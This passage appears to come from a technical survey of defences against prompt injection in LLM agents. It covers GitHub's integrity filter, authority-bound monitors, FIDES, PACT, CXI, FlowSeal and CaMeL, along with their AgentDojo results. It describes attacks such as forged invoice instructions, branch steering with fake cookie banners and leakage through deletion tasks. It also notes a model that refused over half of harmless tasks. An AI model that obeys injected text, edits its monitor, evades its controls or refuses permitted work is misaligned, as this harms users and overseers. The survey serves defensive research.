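2. If the author is on a list of trusted users or bots, the level rises to approved.
3. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to approved. (An approval label is a visible tag, such as "triaged", that a maintainer puts on an issue. It is not an integrity label.)
4. If a maintainer has endorsed the item with an emoji reaction, such as a thumbs-up, the level rises to approved.
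5. If a maintainer has reacted with disapproval, such as a thumbs-down, the level can't exceed a configured cap, normally none. This overrides steps 2 to 4.
6. If the author is on the block list, the agent never sees the item, whatever the earlier steps produced.

Steps 2 to 4 can only raise the level:

new level = max(old level, approved)

so a merged item stays merged. Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a project whose floor is approved. The report starts at none and the agent can't see it. A maintainer tags it "triaged", which raises it to approved and makes it visible. A second maintainer notices an odd instruction near the end and adds a thumbs-down, and the report drops back to none. If the project then blocks the account, no tag or emoji can bring the report back.

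Reactions affect levels only if the project turns that feature on. By default, GitHub then counts only reactions from accounts at approved or above, which stops strangers from endorsing their own posts.

GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* lists the checks in a different order from GitHub Next. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) The software checks the block list first and stops if it finds the author. It then checks for a refusal label, which sets an item's level to none, and after that for trusted users and approval labels. The rules that appear in both lists give the same result in either order. But the specification's list includes refusal labels and omits reactions, while GitHub Next's includes reactions and omits refusal labels. A builder who copies the design therefore has to decide how to treat an issue that has both a refusal label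 and a thumbs-up. It is safer to give the refusal label precedence.

The approval also applies to the whole issue, not just the words the maintainer read. On GitHub, an issue's author can edit it later, and none of the six steps checks for that. A project should also be careful about who can apply the tag. GitHub Next's example uses "triaged" as an approval tag, and agents that sort strangers' issues typically add tags like that. If the sorting agent is allowed to apply the approval tag, a malicious issue could cause it to do so, and agents with a higher floor would then read the issue too.

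### The guard and the monitor

The filter runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and it has two parts. The guard contains the knowledge about GitHub. It examines the tool call and the response, recognises, for instance, that a collaborator wrote a certain comment, and attaches tags such as "approved:myorg/web-app". The reference monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares these tags with the ones the floor requires. It lets an item through only if

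required tags ⊆ item's tags

For this test to match the ranking of levels, a merged item must also have the "approved" tag. If the agent requests twenty issues and three fail the test, the monitor removes those three and returns the rest. If the guard can't label the items separately, the monitor uses one label for the entire response.

The monitor has no information about what any tag means, so GitHub can add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a guard for it without changing the monitor. But the monitor also can't detect labelling mistakes. If the guard marks a stranger's comment as approved, the comment goes through.

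Some workflows also run scripts that fetch GitHub data before the agent starts. A separate filter covers these scripts, but according to GitHub's reference page, it applies only the floor and the list of allowed repositories, not the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval and refusal labels. If a project has blocked a collaborator whose account may be compromised, a script could still save that person's comments to a file for the agent to read.

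### Withholding text or lowering privileges

GitHub's filter, like Biba's strict integrity policy, withholds text and leaves the agent's privileges alone. This is a large advantage for an agent that works unattended on a public project. Under the low-water-mark rule, reading a stranger's comment would lower the agent's privileges, so anyone could stop it from finishing a job by posting one. With a minimum privilege level for authors, the comment never reaches the model, and the person who set up the workflow knows in advance what the agent will be able to do.

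An agent that sorts strangers' issues needs a low floor, though, and the filter then treats everything above that floor alike, so the protection has to come from elsewhere. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes the system GitHub uses, called safe outputs. The agent has read-only access and can only request changes. After it exits, other software discards any kind of change the workflow doesn't allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. These limits are the same whether the agent has read a maintainer's issue or a stranger's. The authority bound would remove only the privileges each author lacks, which seems a better fit for Alice's mail, where nobody can predict whose text a task will need.

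Missing text can also mislead an agent. If the gateway returns a shorter list, an agent that summarises open bugs may report that nothing is urgent when a newcomer has just described a serious fault. The gateway could tell the agent how many issues it removed, but it should probably leave out their titles and the usernames, because strangers choose these and could put instructions in them.

A builder can use both methods, withholding text that the task doesn't need and lowering privileges for the rest.

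### Stolen accounts and leaked data

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if someone takes over a maintainer's account, because it then treats the attacker's comments as approved. The harm depends on the agent's privileges. Under the authority bound, the agent could do only what the maintainer can do, which the attacker can already do from the stolen account. The attacker's comments would remain after the maintainer recovered the account, though, so someone would have to find and remove them. Under a floor, the agent may hold privileges that the maintainer lacks, such as access to another team's private repository, and the attacker could use them through the stolen account.

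The system's other stated limit is that integrity labels don't stop an agent from copying private text into a public comment, though they can keep a stranger's instructions away from the agent. GitHub Next describes a second set of labels that record which repository each piece of data came from, but says the system tracks these labels and does not yet enforce them.

That account is now at least partly out of date. In April 2026, the documentation for GitHub's gateway software, *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), described output channels that accept data only from agents with matching secrecy tags. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), published in October, workflows in private repositories now restrict the output they send to public places by default. A workflow's author can opt out of this restriction, except in strict mode.

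### Labels that are too high or too low

A label that is too high lets the agent keep privileges it should have lost or read text it should never have seen. GitHub had a fault of this kind until March 2026. Public repositories were exempt from the integrity floor if their workflows logged in through a GitHub App, which is an identity for software instead of a person. The exemption applied no matter who had written the text. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 23 March reports the fix and says that untrusted content could have bypassed the checks.

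When the limit is too low, legitimate work stops. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 20 April describes an agent whose job was to tag new issues. The filter removed one issue before the agent could read even its title, so the agent skipped it and posted a note asking the maintainers to look. If the issue was an ordinary bug report, somebody spent a few extra minutes on it because of the filter. On a busy project with many newcomers, the maintainers could end up doing much of the sorting they had set up the agent to do.

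GitHub logs every item that the filter withholds, with its author, the tool call and the reason, and shows a total for each run. The total doesn't distinguish spam from useful bug reports, so someone has to read the items to find out how much work the filter has prevented. GitHub Next recommends starting with a floor of approved, reviewing the log and adjusting from there. But the log doesn't include text that got through because its label was too high, so a maintainer who relies on it will mostly find reasons to lower the floor rather than raise it.

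## Checking every tool call against the authors read so far

Once every piece of text has a label, ordinary code can compute the authority bound as the agent works and compare each tool call with it:

```
B = P(user)
context = the user's request
repeat:
    call = model(context)
    if call is a final answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    if B contains the privilege that call needs:
        result = run(call)
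        for each author a of result:
            B = B ∩ P(a)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    context = context + result
```

The model chooses the call, and the reference monitor handles every other step. The monitor lowers B before new text enters the context, so the model never reads an author's text while holding privileges that the author lacks. It also determines the required privilege from the call itself, because a manipulated model could describe a payment as something harmless.

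Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay for order 118 if the invoice matches the order and Bob has confirmed the delivery. The agent searches her mail for the order number and finds three messages.

| Event | Privileges left |
|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | All six |
| The agent searches Alice's mail | All six |
| Alice's own order enters the context | All six |
| Bob's delivery note enters the context | Read the calendar, send internal mail, file a ticket |
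| The supplier's invoice enters the context | File a ticket |
| The model proposes a payment of $4,900 | Monitor refuses; file a ticket |
| The model proposes a ticket asking the finance team to pay | Monitor allows it; file a ticket |

Bob's note rules out the payment even before the supplier's invoice arrives. The ticket carries the supplier's label because the ticket may repeat a forged account number.

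The agent reaches the invoice only because one search returned all three messages. If it had opened them one at a time, it would have lost access to Alice's mail after Bob's note. Fetching them together is safe because only Alice had influenced the search. *APPA* (2026) also checks returned data before adding it to the context. A monitor that does this could hold back the invoice until the agent has finished any other work that needs Alice's privileges.

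*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) presents a formal version of the rule. Its monitor stores the authors' names instead of B, and at every call it looks up each author's current permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system. If Bob loses a privilege halfway through a task, the next check reflects the change. The monitor also refuses a call if the list of authors is unknown or empty. Without the check for an empty list, a lost record could allow any call, because "every author on the list may do this" is true of a list with nobody on it.

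They also prove that no fixed filter can enforce this rule using only the user's request and the text the model sees. Two runs can have identical text even though an authorised colleague wrote a document in one and a stranger wrote it in the other. The filter has to make the same decision in both runs, so it either lets the stranger's action through or blocks the colleague's. A better model doesn't help, because the information about who wrote the text is still missing.

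Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how much useful work their monitor allows. Their runs on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, only read data, so they don't test how the monitor affects actions such as payments. Evidence of those effects has to come from related systems.

### FIDES

Researchers at Microsoft built one such system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In its detailed form, an integrity label lists everyone who may have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, it applies these rules:

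writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A monitor needs the list of writers to compute the authority bound. But in their experiments, Costa and colleagues used only two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted.

A planner is the part of an agent that manages the conversation with the model and requests tool calls. The basic planner in the paper uses taint tracking, which means copying labels from inputs to everything computed from them. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it with every message. The model's next reply gets that label, on the conservative assumption that every earlier message influenced it. If the reply contains a tool call, the call and all its arguments get the label too. The tool's result gets the combined labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool saves gets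 the same label, so an untrusted email doesn't become trusted when the agent copies it into a file.

Before a tool runs, the software can check two policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

Under the basic planner, one untrusted email is enough to block every later consequential call. FIDES can avoid this by hiding the email from the model. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send her latest three emails to Bob. The software stores their contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model calls the messaging tool with Bob as the recipient and the variable's name as the message, and the software fills in the text. Since the model never saw the emails, their authors couldn't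 influence the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. FIDES hides only the fields that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the model can still see trusted ones.

Some tasks require understanding the hidden text. FIDES can pass it to an isolated reader, a model that reads untrusted text without the main agent's privileges, or reveal it to the main model and accept the worse label.

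Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that when any sequence of tool calls the agent might make is applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the public data ends up the same in both. Because the sequence is fixed, the definition ignores what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if the agent turns on Alice's standard out-of-office notice only when her mail mentions surgery, the notice contains no secret text but still reveals the surgery. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially mean blocking every tool that can change public data once the agent has used a tool that can read secrets.

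### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, with about 70 tools. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases in the original version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900.

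In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent is likely to read it, such as an email or a web page. In the basic attack, this text says that the agent must complete the attacker's task before the user's. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

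AgentDojo reports three main measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues intended for other researchers to add attacks designed for particular defences, because it is easy to build a defence that stops only a known set of attacks.

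Costa and colleagues used a strong version of the basic attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted no real successes against either planner.

That zero depends on some favourable choices. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were very unlikely to miss the attacks in the test. They also left out attacks that they thought AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successes. The policy had blocked some of these, but it had allowed others, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The result is good evidence that the checks enforce the chosen policy, but weaker evidence that the policy or the labels would be right in a real office.

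One banking task shows how a label can grant too much trust. The user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the hidden description. The check allowed this because amounts were labeled as trusted. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger a password change.

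The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. This table shows the percentage of user tasks that OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models tested, completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
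| Basic planner with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Hiding text recovers about 16 percentage points of what the basic planner loses, but FIDES with checks still completes 23 points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. I expect newer models to handle variables better than o1 did, but that can't recover all the lost tasks.

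Costa and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's failures were refusals the policy was designed to produce. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

### Who chose the call and who chose its arguments

An outsider can influence whether the agent calls a tool and which tool it calls, or can influence the value of an argument, such as an account number. In the basic loop, the model reads everything in one context, so every author counts towards both. Once the software hides some text in variables, the authors who could have influenced the choice of tool call can differ from those who could have influenced an argument.

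Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, built a monitor called PACT that checks each argument of a tool call separately. If Alice asks an agent to email her boss a summary of a web page, the page's author may influence the body of the email but not the recipient. PACT gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets the required level of trust by role. On AgentDojo, with the three strongest of five models, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, 8–16 percentage points more than CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task.

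Fan and colleagues state that PACT doesn't cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted arguments. Suppose Alice asks her agent whether the invoice for order 118 is correct, and the supplier's email tells the agent to approve it. The model calls `approve_payment(order=118)`. The order number came from Alice, and the tool takes the amount and account from the company's own records. Every argument passes PACT's check, even though the supplier's email caused the approval.

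Checking only the choice of tool leaves the opposite gap. In the AgentDojo tests, the FIDES policy for sending money checked the label of the call but not those of its arguments. If the invoice is stored in a variable, the agent can decide to pay because Alice asked it to, then take the account number from the invoice. The policy would allow the payment even if that number were forged. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments.

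When the monitor limits a call's authority, it should count everyone who influenced the choice of call or any argument that determines what the call does or whom it affects. It can leave out people who influenced only ordinary message text. Alice's agent could then send Bob a summary of the supplier's email, provided the main model hadn't read the email. It still couldn't pay an account whose number came from the invoice, because the supplier can't make payments for the company.

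### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a monitor, CXI, that covers both kinds of influence. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if an outsider's text led the model to pick it, CXI treats the choice as the outsider's. It checks a call in six steps:

1. Convert the proposed call into a precise record of one action.
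2. Check who influenced each protected field, such as the tool, recipient or file path.
3. Check the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, such as a code change or database command.
4. Check for permission to perform this action now, in the form of a capability, which is an unforgeable token for a stated use.
5. Spend the capability so that nobody can use it again.
6. Run exactly the action in the record.

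The third step handles content that looks like ordinary data but can do harm. A code change may come from a stranger's bug report, so CXI approves the exact changes to the project's files instead of trusting the text. The capability stops an outsider from making the agent repeat an authorised action, such as paying the same invoice twice. An argument check would miss the repeat, because the arguments are just as trusted the second time.

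CXI also lets some outside information through. Trusted code can check a value, such as a file path in an error log, and approve it for one field only. The agent can then use the path to choose which file to open, but not as part of a command.

In 400 test runs on code repositories, CXI let through no unauthorised field, effect or call, and 231 runs completed their tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 produced output that the software couldn't parse, 61 proposed an effect that wasn't authorised, and 35 carried out an authorised action but failed the task. Another 720 runs on AgentDojo gave 199 safe completions, but those runs covered six defence conditions, so they don't give a completion rate for CXI.

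Santos-Grueiro also compared CXI with simplified versions of other designs on 20 attacks. A check on arguments alone stopped 12, while CXI stopped all 20. Both allowed all six legitimate cases. The attacks were designed to exercise particular mechanisms, so the argument check's result is little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

Writing the rules for CXI takes considerable work. The tests involved 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and somebody had to classify every field. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including content that could change a tool's behaviour but was marked harmless in the policy. A company with hundreds of tools would probably make many such mistakes.

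### Who may receive the result

To keep Alice's private mail out of a ticket, the monitor needs a matching check on disclosure, which the authority bound doesn't provide. If an output uses records r₁ to rₙ, the people who may receive it are

readers(r₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(rₙ)

The monitor allows the output only if every recipient is in this set. In the invoice example, the agent still has the privilege to file a ticket after reading the invoice. But if outside contractors can read the ticket queue and Alice's order is confidential, the disclosure check blocks the ticket too. The agent can then do little except report back to Alice.

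*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that applies this kind of check. FlowSeal tracks which protected records the agent has read, and a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It always allows calls to trusted recipients and always blocks calls to untrusted ones. For all other recipients, a separate model checks whether the output reveals anything from the protected records. This model receives only the records and the proposed output, not the conversation that led to it.

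The researchers tested FlowSeal with attacks that look like ordinary office work. In one, an outsider seeking someone's medical details gives the agent a list of true and false entries and asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items under a defence that relied on the agent's instructions, and 2.3% under FlowSeal. In another, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. FlowSeal reduced the leakage from this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal.

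FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best defence it was compared with. Most of that usefulness depends on the separate model's judgement. When the researchers replaced this model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed no tasks, though in that test nobody had approved the recipients and the data's owners ignored requests for permission. A rule that allowed every unknown recipient kept the agent useful but let the shared-document attack leak 24.9% of items.

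Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake. That is a weaker guarantee than a check made entirely by ordinary code would give. They also didn't test prompt injection, which might let an attacker's text influence the separate model through the proposed output. FlowSeal blocked many disclosures that should have gone ahead. When owners were willing to give permission, the agent often failed to ask for it, and only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61.0–85.6% under the other defences.

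In FIDES, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call, though the system can use a language model to process hidden text. Shim and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that FIDES leaves all its policy enforcement to a language model.

### Labels, coverage and control of the monitor

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public. One forgotten label could therefore let a stranger's text trigger a payment without warning. Treating unlabelled output as untrusted would be safer, though it would block more work until the developer added the label.

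Automatic labelling isn't yet reliable enough to remove this problem. Fan and colleagues tested their labelling software on 20 real tools, and it identified the source of the data correctly 77.4% of the time. The software chooses the more restrictive label when it is unsure, so many of its errors may block work instead of letting attacks through. The accuracy figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

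The monitor also has to cover every way the agent can affect the outside world. Santos-Grueiro lists file operations, shell commands, network requests, saved memories and messages to other agents, and for each one describes a way around the monitor that a builder should test. For example, checking the official file-writing tool doesn't protect a file if the agent can write to it with an unchecked shell command. Even the agent's answer to Alice must be checked if her screen loads images from addresses the model wrote. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but their design can check them too.

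Finally, the model must not be able to change the monitor, its labels or the table of privileges. An agent that can edit its own configuration could turn off the check before making a payment. The monitor should also keep the passwords and access tokens for the company's services. If the agent has its own token for the payment service, it can write a short program that pays the supplier directly, bypassing the monitor.

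## Reading untrusted text in a separate model

The monitor lowers the agent's privileges because a stranger's text enters the context of the model that chooses the tool calls. If a second model reads the text instead, the main agent can keep its privileges. But the second model has to report back to the main agent, and the stranger's text may have influenced the report.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant this way. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. An isolated reader, which Willison calls the quarantined LLM, reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes the reader could come under an attacker's control at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the two.

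As in FIDES, the software keeps untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged model only the variables' names. If Alice wants a summary of her latest email, the model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the reader, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and shows it to Alice when the privileged model asks it to.

Willison allowed one exception, for a reader that has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the reader's answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. Any other output, even a summary, stays in a variable, because a summary can repeat an injection.

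Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also doesn't help if Alice pastes a stranger's text into her own request.

### A reader that works for the sender

The commenter who proposed the authority bound in August 2025 suggested a similar way around it, except that the sub-agent that reads the supplier's email counts as the supplier's own agent and may do whatever the supplier may do. The sub-agent turns the email into a structured request. A filter that uses no AI then checks the request's format and rejects anything the supplier isn't entitled to ask for. The main agent sees only what passes. Text long enough to contain an instruction can't reach the main agent unless the software first makes it unreadable, for example by encrypting it, so that the agent can move it but not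 interpret it.

This design needs a more detailed list of privileges. The supplier can't make payments from Alice's company, so a filter that checks for the payment privilege would reject every invoice. But a supplier is normally entitled to submit an invoice for its own order. If the company records that as a separate privilege, the filter can accept the invoice and leave the decision to pay to Alice's side.

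### What an injection can change when the plan is fixed

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler kind of isolation called plan-then-execute. The agent commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. To send today's schedule to the user's boss, it might commit to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

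*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that in the dual-model pattern, an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan but can make the reader's answers wrong. A wrong answer may be all the attacker needs. In an example from the CaMeL paper, which Willison (2025) repeats in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and asks the reader for the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the reader returns the attacker's address, and the assistant follows its plan and sends the document there.

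### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, designed CaMeL to close this gap. It was one of the first systems to combine a fixed plan with labels on the data, and it works as follows:

1. A planner, which is the privileged model, sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. From these it writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
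3. When the program needs to understand some text, it calls the isolated reader with a question and the type of answer it expects.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

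CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are records attached to data, not unforgeable tokens that grant access to a resource.

In one of Willison's examples, the user wants to remind Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in the last email. The planner's program would look roughly like this:

```
message = fetch_latest_email()
bob = reader("What is Bob's address?", message, type=email_address)
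send(to=bob, text="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The address came from the email, so it carries the email's label. The policy always allows the agent to fetch an email, but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't on the user's list of trusted addresses, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

The authority bound could be one of these policies. It would look up the privileges of every source in the labels and deny the call if any source lacked the privilege the call needs. Without such a general policy, somebody has to write one for each tool, and Willison worries about any design that requires ordinary users to do this.

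The separation also has a privacy benefit. Answering questions about a text is easier than planning, so the reader can be a small model on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner then never sees the user's mail.

Since the plan is a program, software can check it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a map of every route through it, then uses a model checker to look for a route that breaks a rule. One rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, the planner receives a description of the route and rewrites the plan. This happens before the agent has called any tool, so a rejected plan doesn't leave a task half done. But the map is only approximate for loops, so the checker can reject some safe plans.

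### The invoice as a program

Alice's request to pay the supplier's invoice if it matches order 118 could become this program:

```
order = get_order(118)
invoice = find_invoice(118)
amount = reader("What is the total, in cents?", invoice, type=integer)
if amount == order.amount:
    pay(order.payee, order.amount)
else:
    tell_user("The invoice does not match the order.")
```

The reader model returns one number, the invoice amount, and ordinary code compares it with the amount in the company's order record. The payee and the amount paid both come from that record. The agent can still look up the order after fetching the invoice, because the invoice never enters the planner's context.

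Suppose someone hides an instruction in the invoice to pay $4,900 to a different account. The reader can't pass on the new account number, but the instruction can still make it return the wrong total. The company pays only if that total matches the order, and the money goes to the supplier's account in the order record. At worst, the attacker can block a genuine payment or cause the company to pay the right supplier when the invoice doesn't match the order. This assumes that the supplier can't change the bank details in the order record, and that the record shows whether the company has already paid.

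A strict monitor would still refuse the payment. The call's arguments don't carry the supplier's label, but the call itself does, because the supplier's number determined whether it was made, and P(supplier) doesn't include payments. Someone authorized to approve payments would have to accept this influence in advance. This is much easier to accept than letting the supplier write to the main agent, because the supplier can now affect only whether the company pays a known amount to a known account.

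### Why a number is safer than a sentence

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design in which the reader may pass the privileged agent only integers, yes-or-no answers and a few other restricted types. The design excludes free text because an instruction needs it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the privileged agent sees the answers and can use them to choose its next step.

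The number of possible answers limits how much an attacker can convey. With a yes-or-no answer, the attacker chooses between two outcomes. A total of up to $5,000 in whole cents has 500,001 possible values, so it can convey about as much as 19 yes-or-no answers. An email address or a paragraph can convey far more, including instructions that a model may obey. An integer with no upper limit could in principle encode a sentence. A model probably wouldn't decode the sentence and obey it, but setting a maximum is easy and removes the possibility.

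An author's influence also depends on how the program uses the answer. In the invoice program, the 500,001 possible totals produce only two outcomes, because the code does nothing with the total except compare it. If the reader supplied the order number instead, a supplier with several open orders could choose which one the company paid. An agent that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about the same email also gives the email's author a hundred choices.

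Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to many documents in a pattern called map-reduce. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate reader examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The agent then emails the files that got a yes. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice. Because each reader sees only one file, a malicious file can't affect the answers about the others.

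A narrow answer can still be wrong, either because of an attack or because the reader mistook a subtotal for the total. The type check confirms only that the answer is a number. If Alice asks the agent to pay once the goods have arrived, and a forged delivery note leads the reader to answer yes, the program will pay for goods that never arrived. A yes-or-no answer is safe to act on only if a wrong yes and a wrong no would both be acceptable.

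### How attackers choose between branches

The more branches a program has, the more chances an attacker has to cause a wrong answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Many branches depend on a reader's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible.

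An attacker can design an advertisement to look like a cookie banner. The reader reports a banner, the program follows the branch that closes it, and the click opens the attacker's website, even though the attacker hasn't added anything to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Tool policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a banner on one page and confirm a payment on another.

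In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested the adapted CaMeL, without data policies, on 74 such attacks, and 87.8% succeeded. Against an ordinary agent with no isolation, 90.5% succeeded, so a fixed plan provides almost no protection against attacks of this kind.

Their own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits cover which websites and tools the branch may use and, where possible, which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks the outgoing web requests and tool calls instead of the clicks. COBRA blocked every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. The invoice program has the same protection, since its payment branch can only pay the payee and amount listed in the order.

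Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't verify the answer that selected the branch or prevent repeats of a permitted request. If Alice's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted text can establish, COBRA's planner is supposed to prompt her before it commits to a plan. The invoice total is such a fact, so she might have to answer a question about every invoice.

### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

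Two groups have rerun CaMeL on parts of AgentDojo with recent models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used the banking tasks, and Zhou and colleagues used the Slack tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. With the policies off, CaMeL still separates the planner from the reader, but it doesn't check labels before tool calls.

| Tasks | Planner and reader | Policies off | Policies on |
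|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | Opus 4.7 | 71% | 24% |
| Slack | Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| Slack | GPT 5.4 | 81% | 24% |
| Slack | Sonnet 5 | 62% | 19% |

The samples are small, with 16 banking tasks run three times each and 21 Slack tasks run once. But the policies stopped every model from completing a large share of the tasks, because many tasks require using an untrusted value where the policies forbid it. If Alice asks the agent to pay a bill using the account number printed on it, the reader can find the number without putting the bill's text in the planner's context, but the number keeps the bill's untrusted label, so the policies block the payment.

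Separating the models lowers task completion even without policies, though the loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL on each of them without policies. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 78.4% to 38.1%, and GPT-5.5's from 86.6% to 73.2%. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the rest, its rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. A stronger planner can anticipate more of what it will find, but a policy will still reject a forbidden value.

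The separation stops many attacks without any policies. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a request to summarise transactions. In the other 47, a normal plan might already include every step the attack needs. A few attacks succeeded with policies off, but once policies were on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

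In CaMeL's original evaluation, AgentDojo counted two injections as successful. One was a false alarm caused by the agent quoting a hotel review word for word. In the other, the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues treat this second case as outside CaMeL's threat model. The agent did what the user asked, and nothing in the labels could distinguish the false payment details from genuine ones.

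### Gaps in the label tracking

CaMeL's policies depend on the interpreter passing labels on correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several cases in which it doesn't. In one, the interpreter updates the labels of variables only on the branch that the program takes, so a variable can reveal whether Alice's bank balance is high while still being labelled public. Pistoia and colleagues' rules address this problem of skipped branches.

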